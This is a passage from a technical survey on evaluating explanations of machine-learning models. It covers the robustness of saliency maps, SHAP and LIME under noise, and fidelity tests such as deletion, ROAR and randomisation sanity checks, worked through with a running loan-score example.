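The Lipschitz estimate is larger when a jump in the explanation is closer to the input, while maximum sensitivity depends only on the size of the jump. Neither measure has a set threshold for calling an explanation robust. Both depend on the scale of the explanation's scores, so a method that reports percentages looks a hundred times less robust than one that reports the same scores as fractions.

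Neither formula includes the prediction, so the tester has to check separately that it stayed the same. *FAR* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2020) builds this check into its definition by comparing only inputs that the model puts in the same class. The prediction can still change somewhat, since a classifier's confidence can fall from 99% to 51% without a change of class.

### Swapping two nearly equal ratings

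The loan score from the first section, the lower of an applicant's two ratings, shows how much methods can differ on these measures. Applicants with ratings of (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51) both get a score of 0.50, and their ratings are $0.01\sqrt2$, or about 0.014, apart. Integrated gradients and Shapley values use a baseline of (0, 0) here.

| Method | Explanation at (0.51, 0.50) | Explanation at (0.50, 0.51) | Change divided by distance | Maximum sensitivity at (0.51, 0.50), radius 0.02 |
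|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 100 | 1.41 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0.50) | (0.50, 0) | 50 | 0.72 |
| Shapley values | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0 | 0.014 |

Integrated gradients is no more robust than the gradient here. Its ratio is half as large because its scores add up to 0.50, while the gradient's add up to 1. Both explanations change by 141% of their original size.

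The gradient's ratio grows without limit as the ratings get closer. The gradient is (0, 1) on one side of the tie and (1, 0) on the other, so crossing the tie always changes it by $\sqrt2$, however short the step. If the ratings differ by 0.001 instead of 0.01, swapping them gives a ratio of 1,000. A search for the local Lipschitz estimate at (0.51, 0.50) would give a larger ratio than swapping those ratings does, approaching 200, because the shortest route across the tie is half as long as the swap.

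The Shapley values are robust because each is half of the lower rating, and the lower rating can't change faster than the input does. The ratio of the change in the Shapley values to the change in the input never exceeds about 0.71. But the values don't show that raising the first rating alone would achieve nothing, which the applicant might want to know.

With an approval threshold of 0.51, a counterfactual explanation gives both applicants the same target, the nearest approved applicant at (0.51, 0.51). But the advice reverses, since one applicant has to raise the second rating and the other has to raise the first. A robustness score for counterfactuals therefore depends on whether the tester compares the targets or the advice.

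### The early experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested seven methods: LIME, SHAP, the gradient as a saliency map, gradient times input, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time) and occlusion (which covers parts of the input and records how the output changes). Slight changes to images of handwritten digits affected the explanations from all seven, and LIME's most of all. In one photograph of a dog, they found an almost invisible change that lowered the predicted probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but made the saliency map look very different.

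Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that methods which query the model on altered inputs, such as LIME and SHAP, are generally less robust than methods that use gradients. This seems to contradict the loan example, where Shapley values were the most robust. One likely reason is sampling noise. If two runs of LIME on the same input differ by 0.01, and the tester moves the input by 0.001, the ratio is about 10 even if the move had no effect. A search for the largest ratio will also tend to pick out runs with unusually large noise. They report no reruns on unchanged inputs, which would separate this noise from the effect of moving the input.

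The stability of an explanation also depends on the model. For most of the tabular data, the models were random forests, whose output jumps whenever an input crosses one of the trees' cut-off points. An accurate explanation may therefore have to jump too. With a simple linear classifier, LIME and SHAP both gave steady explanations.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for pairs of images that a person cannot tell apart and that get the same label but very different explanations. They took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and applied three explanation methods: the gradient, integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image. They then altered the photographs with either random noise, which moved every pixel value up or down by a fixed small amount, or adversarial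 noise, which is designed to change the explanation as much as possible while keeping the label.

With random noise of size 8 (pixel values usually run from 0 to 255), the original and noisy images shared on average less than 30% of their 1,000 most important pixels, for all three methods. This is still far more than the 2% or so expected by chance, since images for such networks typically have about 50,000 pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. A viewer might therefore notice much less change than one would expect from the low overlap.

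Adversarial noise changed the explanations far more. In a photograph of a truck, it moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it without changing the label. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate. Adversarial noise also affected influence functions, which explain a prediction by the training examples that mattered most to it. Across 200 photographs of roses and sunflowers, an average of only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. Random noise of a similar size left the ranking largely intact, with a correlation of 0.8.

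Adversarial noise matters when someone has a motive to mislead, such as a lender who wants an auditor to see harmless reasons for its decisions. A hospital with no such adversary mainly needs to know how compression or poor lighting in a photograph affects its explanations.

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans and colleagues (2017) added the same uninformative constant to every input and adjusted the network to cancel it, so the original and adjusted networks gave identical outputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report that most saliency methods failed to give the same explanation after such simple transformations and were very sensitive to the choice of reference point.

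This can happen with the loan score. Suppose the lender starts recording the first rating on a scale that is one point higher, and the model subtracts the point before computing the score. The applicant with (0.51, 0.50) now appears as (1.51, 0.50), but the score is still 0.50 and the gradient is still (0, 1). Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gave (0, 0.50) before the change and now gives about (1.495, 0.005), so almost all the importance has moved to the first rating. On the new scale, a baseline of 0 stands for a first rating of −1, which no applicant has. If the lender also moves the baseline to (1, 0), integrated gradients gives (0, 0.50) again. The explanation changed because the baseline did not move with the data, so a more robust model would not fix the problem.

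### Why a small change can turn the gradient

A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so its gradient explanation is perfectly robust. In a curved model, a small change $\delta$ in the input changes the gradient by approximately

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta$$

where $S$ is the score and $H$ is the Hessian, the table of the score's second derivatives. Ghorbani and colleagues use this to explain why large inputs are vulnerable. They take a very simple curved model, $S = g(w^{T}x)$, which computes a weighted sum and passes it through a curve $g$. The relative change in each feature's importance is then

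$$\frac{(w^{T}\delta)\,g''(w^{T}x)}{g'(w^{T}x)}$$

The noise enters only through $w^{T}\delta$. Consider a model with 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01, and noise that moves each input up or down by $\epsilon$. If the signs are random, the noise mostly cancels and $w^{T}\delta$ is typically about $\epsilon$. If every sign matches the sign of its weight, the effects add up to $100\,\epsilon$. The advantage of designed noise over random noise grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which fits Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that explanations of much smaller images were harder to disturb.

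In the simple model, noise changes all importance scores by the same factor, so their order stays the same, and the noise that changes the scores most also changes the prediction most. Neither holds in deeper networks. Ghorbani and colleagues show that in a two-layer network, the input direction that most changes the explanation can differ from the one that most changes the prediction. An adversary can then alter the input to change the explanation without changing the prediction.

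Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, describe the same problem in terms of shape. All inputs with the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is always at right angles to it. Someone who walks along the contour never changes the output, but the gradient turns wherever the contour bends. If $n(x)$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, then

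$$\|n(x)-n(x')\|\le \kappa_{\max}\, d(x,x')$$

where $\kappa_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature of the surface and $d$ is the distance along it. A surface that bends gently therefore limits how far anyone can manipulate the explanation without changing the output. On a sharply curved one, a short walk can turn the gradient almost anywhere.

The applicants with a loan score of 0.50 form an L-shaped contour, the worst possible shape, with its corner at (0.50, 0.50). The applicants at (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51) are on different arms, so the contour turns through a right angle between them. The Hessian formula does not capture this turn at all, because both arms are straight and all second derivatives are zero on each side of the corner.

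Networks with ReLU units have many such corners. Dombrowski and colleagues round them off by replacing ReLU with a smooth curve called softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right)$$

A smaller $\beta$ gives a rounder corner. The loan score can be written as $x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, so the same replacement works there. With $\beta=10$, the gradient at (0.51, 0.50) is about (0.475, 0.525), and the gradient never changes by more than $\beta/2$, or 5, times the change in the input. However, the score drops from 0.50 to about 0.44. If the lender keeps the old score for its decisions and uses the rounded version only for explanations, applicants get an explanation of a slightly different model.

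### Corrupted medical images

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ordinary and adversarial noise separately. They trained eight networks on skin photographs, chest X-rays and retinal scans, and applied ten explanation methods. For ordinary noise, they reduced the contrast, compressed the image as a JPEG, or added speckle, a grainy noise.

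The table shows two of the measures used to compare explanations, for one network (ResNet50) on skin photographs. The network's accuracy on clean images was 0.91. Structural similarity rates how alike two maps look, with 1 for identical maps. Agreement is calculated after blurring each map slightly, so that highlighting a neighbouring pixel counts as a near match. Grad-CAM++ draws a coarse map from a late layer of the network.

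| Corruption | Accuracy | Grad-CAM++: agreement | Grad-CAM++: structural similarity | SmoothGrad: agreement | SmoothGrad: structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Speckle | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Only the contrast test fits the definition of robustness. Compression lowered the network's accuracy by 14 percentage points and speckle by 18, so many predictions must have changed, and a new prediction may well need a new explanation. Grad-CAM++ did well in the contrast test, which is partly to be expected because its maps are coarse and have little fine detail to lose.

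SmoothGrad's scores barely depend on the type of corruption. Even adversarial noise, on a sample of 100 images, gave 0.78 and 0.62. SmoothGrad adds random noise of its own, so two runs on the same unaltered image would also differ. Much of the difference probably comes from SmoothGrad's own noise, and a rerun on the clean image would show whether it does.

Under adversarial noise, the results ranged from poor to almost perfect. For one vision transformer on retinal scans, the AttnLRP method kept a structural similarity of 1.00, while another method, LibraGrad, fell to 0.59. When skin photographs were JPEG-compressed, AttnLRP had better structural similarity on the same type of network (0.76 against 0.42), but LibraGrad had better agreement (0.79 against 0.59). Repetto and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every measure under ordinary noise. The near-perfect adversarial result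 needs some caution, because the search may have missed damaging noise.

### Small errors in business data

Business records contain small errors of their own, such as rounded incomes and late updates. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose an index for them called CIES. It adds random noise of about 3% to the numerical features, explains 20 noisy copies of each case, and compares the results with the original explanation:

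$$\mathrm{CIES}(x)=\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{\bar D}{\sum_j w_j|\phi_j(x)|}\right),\qquad D=\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x')|$$

$\bar D$ is the average of $D$ over the copies. The weight $w_j$ is inversely proportional to the feature's rank, so changes in the top features count most. With 20 features, the top five have 63.5% of the weight. A score of 1 means nothing changed, and 0 means the change was at least as large as the explanation. If the swapped loan applicant is the only copy, the gradient and integrated gradients both score 0 and Shapley values score 1. Dividing by the size of the explanation removes the misleading factor of two between the gradient and integrated gradients.

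Văduva and colleagues designed the weights in CIES to catch changes in the main reason for a decision, but the index can miss such a change. In the previous section, different background samples gave an applicant's ratings SHAP scores of (0.103, 0.097) or (0.097, 0.103). If a small change in the input had the same effect, the top reason would change and CIES would still be 0.94.

Văduva and colleagues applied the index to three datasets and four types of model built from decision trees. SHAP has an exact algorithm for such models, so sampling noise does not affect these scores. The table shows the results for data on whether employees left their jobs. Only 16% of the employees left, so the researchers also trained each model on data balanced with synthetic examples of leavers.

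| Model | CIES, original data | CIES, balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.936 | 0.772 |
| XGBoost | 0.808 | 0.761 |
| LightGBM | 0.936 | 0.700 |
| CatBoost | 0.961 | 0.867 |

Balancing the data improved all four models' F1 scores, which measure how well they find leavers, but made their explanations less robust. For some employees, LightGBM's explanations scored 0 for robustness. On the other two datasets, which were less unbalanced, the effect was smaller and sometimes reversed.

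Random forests' high score of 0.973 on the credit data may partly reflect how the noise was applied, since it left the 13 categorical features out of 20 unchanged. A low score doesn't always mean the explanation is faulty, because SHAP values have to change whenever the prediction does, since their sum depends on it. Văduva and colleagues found that the correlation between CIES and the stability of the prediction was 0.72 for random forests and between 0.33 and 0.44 for the other models, so CIES partly measures the model.

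How stable a model's explanations appear also depends on the measure. On a Lipschitz-based score from 0 to 1, random forests got 0.84 and CatBoost 0.31, although their average CIES scores were almost the same (0.927 and 0.924). Văduva and colleagues attribute the gap to unimportant features with volatile scores, which dominate a worst-case measure. A difference in units may also contribute. By default, SHAP software explains random forests in probabilities and boosted models such as CatBoost in log-odds, which cover a wider range. The Lipschitz score does not correct for this.

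CIES scores on the original data fell to between 0.52 and 0.83 when LIME replaced SHAP. These lower scores reflect both the robustness of the explanations and LIME's variation from run to run.

### Explanations written by language models

Online shops can use a language model to explain a recommendation in words. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RobustExplain*, tested how these explanations change when a customer's history changes. They invented a shop with 200 products and 100 customers, then altered the histories of 20 customers in five ways: adding random purchases, shuffling the order, adding purchases from unusual categories, replacing some purchases, and deleting details. Applying each alteration at five strengths and testing four language models gave 2,000 pairs of explanations for the same recommended product.

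Zhang and colleagues' score combines overlap in words, keywords, phrasing and length, and is 1 for identical texts. Average scores ranged from 0.49 for the two smallest models to 0.53 for the largest, Llama 3.1 70B. They describe this as moderate robustness.

The average score fell only from 0.533 for the mildest alterations to 0.524 for the strongest. If the altered histories were the main cause of the differences between explanations, stronger alterations should have lowered the score much more. A language model can word the same explanation differently each time, and Zhang and colleagues report no comparison of two explanations for an unchanged history. Without that comparison, a score of 0.5 could mostly reflect ordinary variation in wording.

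Every change in an explanation also lowers the score, even when the change is justified. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled one customer's history, the explanation no longer mentioned a recent trend towards summer clothing and instead referred to a general interest in fashion. This was sensible, because the shuffled dates no longer supported a trend. Zhang and colleagues accept that explanations should respond to real changes in preferences, and they do not treat scores near 0.50 as a failure. All four models date from 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

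### Smoothing the explanation

The simplest remedy is to average the explanations of many noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad does this with the gradient. If the noise added to each rating has a standard deviation of 0.1, the loan applicant with (0.51, 0.50) still has a lower second rating in about 53% of the copies, so the average gradient is about (0.47, 0.53). For the applicant with (0.50, 0.51), it is (0.53, 0.47). The ratio of change to distance falls from 100 to about 5.6.

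The user decides how much smoothing to apply. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, the average is about (0.24, 0.76) and the ratio is 52. More noise makes the explanation more robust but less informative about this applicant.

The original gradient showed that only the second rating mattered for a small change. The average instead shows how often each rating is the lower one among imaginary applicants nearby. An applicant who reads (0.47, 0.53) and raises only the first rating will see no improvement in the score.

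Smoothing also adds randomness to a method that had none. With 50 noisy copies, each average score varies by about 0.07 from run to run. This is more than the 0.06 difference between the two ratings, so their order could reverse when the lender runs the method again on the same applicant. Using thousands of copies would fix that but would take more computing time.

Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, replace the average with the median in their method, MeTFA. The median resists extreme values. If nine copies give a feature a score of 0.1 and one gives it 5, the average is 0.59 and the median is 0.1. MeTFA also tests whether a feature's median score is above a user-chosen threshold. If the true median is below the threshold, each copy has at most an even chance of scoring above it, so the method can count the copies that do and compare that count with the number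 of heads in as many fair coin tosses. The test works for any distribution of scores and doesn't need a large sample.

For the loan applicant, with a threshold of 0.5 and 100 noisy copies, the second rating's gradient would be above the threshold in about 53 copies. The test requires at least 59 for 95% confidence, so it would usually mark neither rating as important, which seems fair for a near-tie. With 10,000 copies, about 5,280 would be above the threshold and the test would require only 5,083, so it would mark the second rating as important. Swapping the ratings would then reverse the result. The test helps users avoid reading too much into a small sample, but it can't remove a real jump.

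Gan and colleagues tested MeTFA with several explanation methods for images, including the gradient and LIME, and with one for text. They report that it reduced instability more than SmoothGrad did on images and only slightly affected the explanations' fidelity to the model on the original input.

### Training a smoother model

Another option is to change the model. Ivankay and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective:

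$$\min_\theta \sum_x \Big\{\ell(x,y,f)+\lambda \max_{\|\tilde x-x\|<\epsilon} d\big[\phi(\tilde x),\phi(x)\big]\Big\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual error on example $x$ with label $y$, $\theta$ are the weights of model $f$, and $d$ measures how different two explanations are. Training searches for the nearby input whose explanation differs most from that of $x$, then adjusts the weights to reduce that difference. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much robust explanations matter relative to accurate predictions. A second version also trains the model to keep its predictions steady under adversarial noise.

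One study used integrated gradients as the explanation and tested a new training method on five image datasets. The method produced more robust explanations than earlier training methods on the two simplest datasets and about equally robust ones on the other three. The study also found that a network's starting weights affect how robust its explanations are, so a single training run is weak evidence for any such method.

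These penalties change what the model computes. A lender that wants robust gradients for its loan score has to smooth the score where the two ratings tie, which changes the scores of applicants near the tie. This may be acceptable for a photo classifier, but it is harder to justify when the rule has a reason, for example if the lender uses the lower rating because one weakness is enough to make a loan risky. A team that has to explain a model already in use can't apply these penalties, because it can't retrain the model.

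### Guarantees for methods that remove features

Experiments only cover the inputs that someone tried. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves limits on how much explanations can change for a family of methods that score features by removing them, including Shapley values and occlusion. The proof assumes that the model's output never changes by more than a constant $L$ times the change in its input.

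The argument for Shapley values is short. If the method replaces missing features with a fixed baseline, or with values drawn from the data regardless of the features that remain, then the output with some features missing also changes by at most $L$ times the change in the input. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two such outputs, so it changes by at most $2L$ times as much. For $d$ features together, this gives

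$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\le 2\sqrt d\,L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

The loan score has two features and $L=1$, so the limit is about 2.8, well above the true maximum of 0.71. The gradient has no such limit, because the slope of a slowly changing function can still jump.

The guarantee weakens when the method fills in missing features based on the remaining ones, as conditional SHAP does. Lin and colleagues then have to replace $L$ with $L+2BM$, where $B$ is the largest size the output can have and $M$ limits how fast the distribution of the missing features changes as the remaining ones change. For two normally distributed features, $M$ depends on their correlation. If $L$ and $B$ are both 1, $L+2BM$ is 1 for uncorrelated features, about 4.1 at a correlation of 0.9, and about 11 at 0.99. For some data no finite $M$ exists, so the guarantee does not apply.

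The assumption about the model holds for most neural networks, but $L$ may be very large. If each of ten layers can double a difference, multiplying across the layers gives a safe value of 1,024, and a guarantee that loose has little practical use. The outputs of random forests and boosted trees jump at cut-off points, so no finite $L$ exists for them. Lin and colleagues' result therefore doesn't cover any of the models in Văduva and colleagues' experiments. It does give a reason to train smoother networks, since a smaller $L$ tightens the limit for every method in the family.

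### Unstable methods and unstable models

A large change in an explanation can come from the method or from the model. Sampling noise in LIME and a baseline that no longer matches the data are problems with the method. The reversal of the loan score's gradient comes from the model, because a different rating is the lower one for each applicant. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same distinction about their own results, where the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images and the two maps differ because the network is fragile.

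*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) describes measures, proposed by Agarwal and colleagues, that are meant to allow for this. They compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model's output or internal activity, as well as with the change in the input. A large change in the explanation is then less suspicious if the model's output or internal activity also changed a lot. But the measure based on outputs would still rate the loan score's gradient as extremely unstable, even though the gradient is correct both times, because the output is 0.50 for both applicants.

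Whether an explanation should reflect a model's sensitivity to small input changes depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine an image classifier that relies on both the object and background noise, where the noise that matters varies from image to image. An engineer debugging the classifier needs to see that noise, but someone who wants to learn about the objects needs the features that matter consistently. For the second purpose, the explanation may have to be more robust than the model.

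Robustness is also easy to achieve without explaining anything. A program that gave every applicant the scores (0.25, 0.25) would get a perfect result on the Lipschitz estimate, maximum sensitivity and CIES, whatever model the lender used.

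## Whether an explanation matches what the model does

Suppose an explanation method for photographs returns the same picture, a bright spot in the middle, for every image and every model. Like the program that gave every loan applicant the same scores, it is perfectly stable and robust, but nobody can learn anything about a model from it. The gradient of the loan score, by contrast, flips when two nearly equal ratings swap places, but this instability correctly reflects what the model does.

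The constant picture lacks fidelity. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines fidelity as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Plausibility, by contrast, is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. The newsgroup classifier's reliance on the header word "Posting" was implausible but real. A more plausible explanation that listed words about religion would have hidden the flaw.

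Fidelity is also independent of the model's accuracy, as *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) points out. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction shows what led the model to the wrong answer.

Testing fidelity is hard because nobody has the correct explanation of a large network to compare with. Researchers can instead test an explanation method on a model that people can read, such as a small decision tree. If the tree uses only three features, a faithful explanation should give the others no credit. But a method that works on a small tree may fail on a large network, so researchers mostly rely on indirect tests.

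### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

For a surrogate model, the simplest test is to compare its outputs with those of the model it imitates:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(B(x_i),E(x_i)\big)$$

Here $B$ is the model, $E$ is the surrogate, and $L$ measures their agreement on input $x_i$. If $L$ is 1 when the two make the same decision and 0 otherwise, a surrogate that matches the model on 95 of 100 applicants has a fidelity of 95%.

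A high score shows that the surrogate predicts the model's decisions, but the surrogate may reach them in a different way. If every applicant pays 20% of their income in tax, a surrogate that uses only tax can agree perfectly with a model that uses only income. A surrogate that approves everyone also scores 95% if the model approves 95% of applicants. When SHAP scores all the features, the scores add up to the prediction by design, so their agreement with the output doesn't show whether SHAP divided the credit correctly.

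The average can also hide poor explanations for some groups. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, trained neural networks and logistic regressions on data about income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They measured how well LIME, SHAP and two kinds of global surrogate agreed with these models for each sex or racial group.

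The largest gap was in the bar exam data, where LIME's fidelity to the neural network was 21.4 percentage points below the average for the worst-off of five racial groups. For logistic regression, which is much closer to the straight lines that LIME fits, the gap was 2.0 points. In the income data, LIME's fidelity to the network differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but the worse-off sex was only 6.9 points below the average. These figures imply that the worse-off sex made up about two-thirds of the data, so the larger group can have the worse explanations. SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, but gaps appeared when it used only some of them, which people often do to keep explanations short.

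Balagopalan and colleagues also proved that such errors can change how fair a model looks. Let $\mathrm{DP}$ be the difference between two groups' approval rates, and $\bar\epsilon$ the surrogate's average error, $E-B$, within a group. Then

$$\mathrm{DP}_E-\mathrm{DP}_B=\bar\epsilon_1-\bar\epsilon_0$$

Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and its surrogate approves 50% of each. The surrogate underestimates the approval rate for men by 10 points and overestimates it for women by 10, which hides the model's 20-point gap. An auditor who saw only the surrogate would think the lender approved men and women equally often.

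Refitting LIME's linear model with more weight on the cases it first got wrong narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets but did not close them. For surrogate decision trees, adding copies of cases from smaller groups mostly made no significant difference.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Yeh and colleagues, who also proposed maximum sensitivity, test the scores themselves. Their measure, infidelity, treats an explanation as a prediction of how the output will change when the input does:

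$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{T}I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a change subtracted from the input, $\phi^{T}I$ is the drop in output that the explanation predicts, and the term in brackets is the actual drop. Lower values are better. The tester chooses which changes to try.

That choice can determine which explanation scores better. The loan applicant with ratings of 0.51 and 0.50 has a gradient of (0, 1) and Shapley values of 0.25 each, or slopes of about 0.49 and 0.50 per unit of rating. If the tester lowers one rating at a time by 0.001, the gradient predicts the change in the score exactly, and the Shapley slopes do not. If the tester instead sets one rating at a time to zero, the score drops by 0.50 each time, and the Shapley values are more accurate. They predict a drop of 0.25 each time, for an average squared error of 0.0625, while the gradient predicts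 drops of 0 and 0.50, for an error of 0.125.

### Deleting and inserting features

The most common tests for image explanations use only the ranking of the features. In the deletion test, the tester replaces the most important pixels with a baseline, such as black, a few at a time, and records the model's score for the original class. If the ranking is good, the score should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the score curve is better. The insertion test starts from the baseline image and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives formal versions of both.

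For text, two similar measures use a selected set of words instead of a full ranking. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's score when the tester deletes those words, and sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps only those words. A faithful selection should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

All these tests can mislead, because a photograph with most of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the model's training data, and a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can be erratic. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested an image classifier that was right on 76.68% of ordinary photographs. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained and tested on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels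 therefore still held most of the information needed for the task, and most of the original fall came from the images' unfamiliarity.

The result also depends on the baseline, which is whatever replaces the deleted pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods and found that their ranking changed with the baseline. They proved that this happens even for linear models. Suppose a model's output is three times the first feature plus the second, and the input is (1, 5). Setting the first feature to zero changes the output by 3, and setting the second to zero changes it by 5, so the second ranks higher, as it does with gradient times input. Adding equal noise to each feature changes the output three times as much through the first, so the first ranks higher, as it does with the gradient.

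Insertion seems more dependable in that its rankings barely changed across 11 baselines, but Picard and colleagues found that explanations earned 80% of their insertion score on images far from the training data. The test starts with an image that is all baseline, so a method scores well mostly by quickly restoring an image that resembles the training data. Explanations earned most of their deletion score on images closer to ordinary ones. None of the existing baselines they tried both removed the information and kept the images close to the training data. Their own baseline, which they compute separately for each model, improved this trade-off.

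Researchers still use both tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) scores methods by their insertion score minus their deletion score. It repeats the calculation with two ways of altering pixels because earlier work had found the results sensitive to such settings.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues addressed this by retraining the model, in a test they named ROAR (remove and retrain). They ranked the pixels in every training and test image with an attribution method, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch. Because the new networks were trained on images altered in the same way, a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels held useful information. They compared 18 versions of attribution methods on three image datasets, with five training runs on each altered dataset. As controls that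 don't use the model, they also removed pixels at random and along the edges found by a standard filter.

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient that drops negative signals on the way back through the network) did worse than random removal at every percentage and on every dataset. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why.

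Later work suggests that the test itself is part of the answer. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in ROAD, a variant that avoids retraining. A plausible reason is that a retrained network can predict a single missing pixel from its neighbours more easily than a whole missing patch. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) offers some direct evidence. Its method did slightly worse on ROAR than two methods with smoother maps, and smoothing its maps removed the difference.

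The order of removal matters too. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that some methods score well on ROAR when the tester removes the most relevant features first but badly when the tester starts with the least relevant, and others do the reverse. The survey describes the same problem for most tests that don't retrain the model.

A more basic limitation of ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that it tests new models rather than the one the method explained. If the tester removes income from the lender's data and retrains, the new model can use tax and be just as accurate. Income then looks unimportant, even if the original model used nothing else. To address this, they suggest removing features in stages and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once every copy of the information is gone. Such a drop would show that income and tax matter together, but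 not which of them the original model used.

### Suppressor variables

A model can also rely on a feature that, by itself, is unrelated to what it predicts. Suppose a warehouse predicts the weight of fruit in a crate from the weight of the full crate and the weight of the empty one. The best model subtracts the empty weight from the full weight. If the warehouse fills crates without regard to their empty weight, that weight by itself is no help in predicting the weight of the fruit, but subtracting it removes the crate's share of the total. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

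The gradient here is (1, −1), and its infidelity is zero for every possible change. Shapley values also attribute part of the prediction to the empty crate's weight. If the full crate weighs 12 kg and the empty crate 2 kg, and the baseline is their averages of 10.5 kg and 1.5 kg, the Shapley values are +1.5 and −0.5. Both explanations are faithful to the model, but a reader could easily conclude from them that heavier crates hold less fruit, which is false.

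This matters most when people use explanations to learn about the world. A researcher who looks for signs of a disease in a model's attributions may pick out a measurement that only corrects for scanner noise. Shanklin and colleagues cite work by Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and colleagues, who have studied such suppressor variables and argue that researchers should formally specify what an explanation is meant to achieve. Giving credit to the crate is right if the goal is to learn what the model uses, but wrong if the goal is to learn what is related to the fruit.

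Suppressors also complicate the main argument for retraining made by Hooker and colleagues, who built a dataset with 16 features, all affected by the same random disturbance. Only four also contained the signal, which was about ten times weaker than the disturbance. They then removed features in the order given by the worst possible ranking, starting with the 12 that lacked the signal. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they treated as a false result. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they began to remove the other four.

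However, a linear model fitted to such data will generally use the 12 features, because they help it estimate the disturbance and subtract it, just as the empty crate does. Removing them therefore makes its predictions worse. The test without retraining correctly showed that the model used these features, even though the task did not need them, as ROAR correctly showed.

### Randomising the model

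The constant picture would fail a much simpler test, which is to change the model and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two versions in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down or in one layer at a time. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled a 7, and trained a network to memorise them. They then compared the explanations of the altered and normal networks on the same images.

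The gradient and Grad-CAM, the method on which Grad-CAM++ is based, changed substantially and passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, even when every layer was random. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. Someone could easily take such a map for a good explanation, because the edges of a bird are where a person would expect a bird classifier to look.

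For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depends on how one compares the maps. After randomisation, the bird was still visible and ranking the pixels by the size of their scores gave a similar order, but the similarity disappeared when Adebayo and colleagues took account of whether each score was positive or negative. The bird stays visible because both methods multiply by the input. In an image of a digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the gradient, and the digit's shape appears even when the gradient is random.

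*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned how much failing the weight test proves, because it found that the results depend on the images. If a picture contains one object, the maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight that object, since there is little else to highlight. On pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed, so the checks gave no reason to prefer one to the other.

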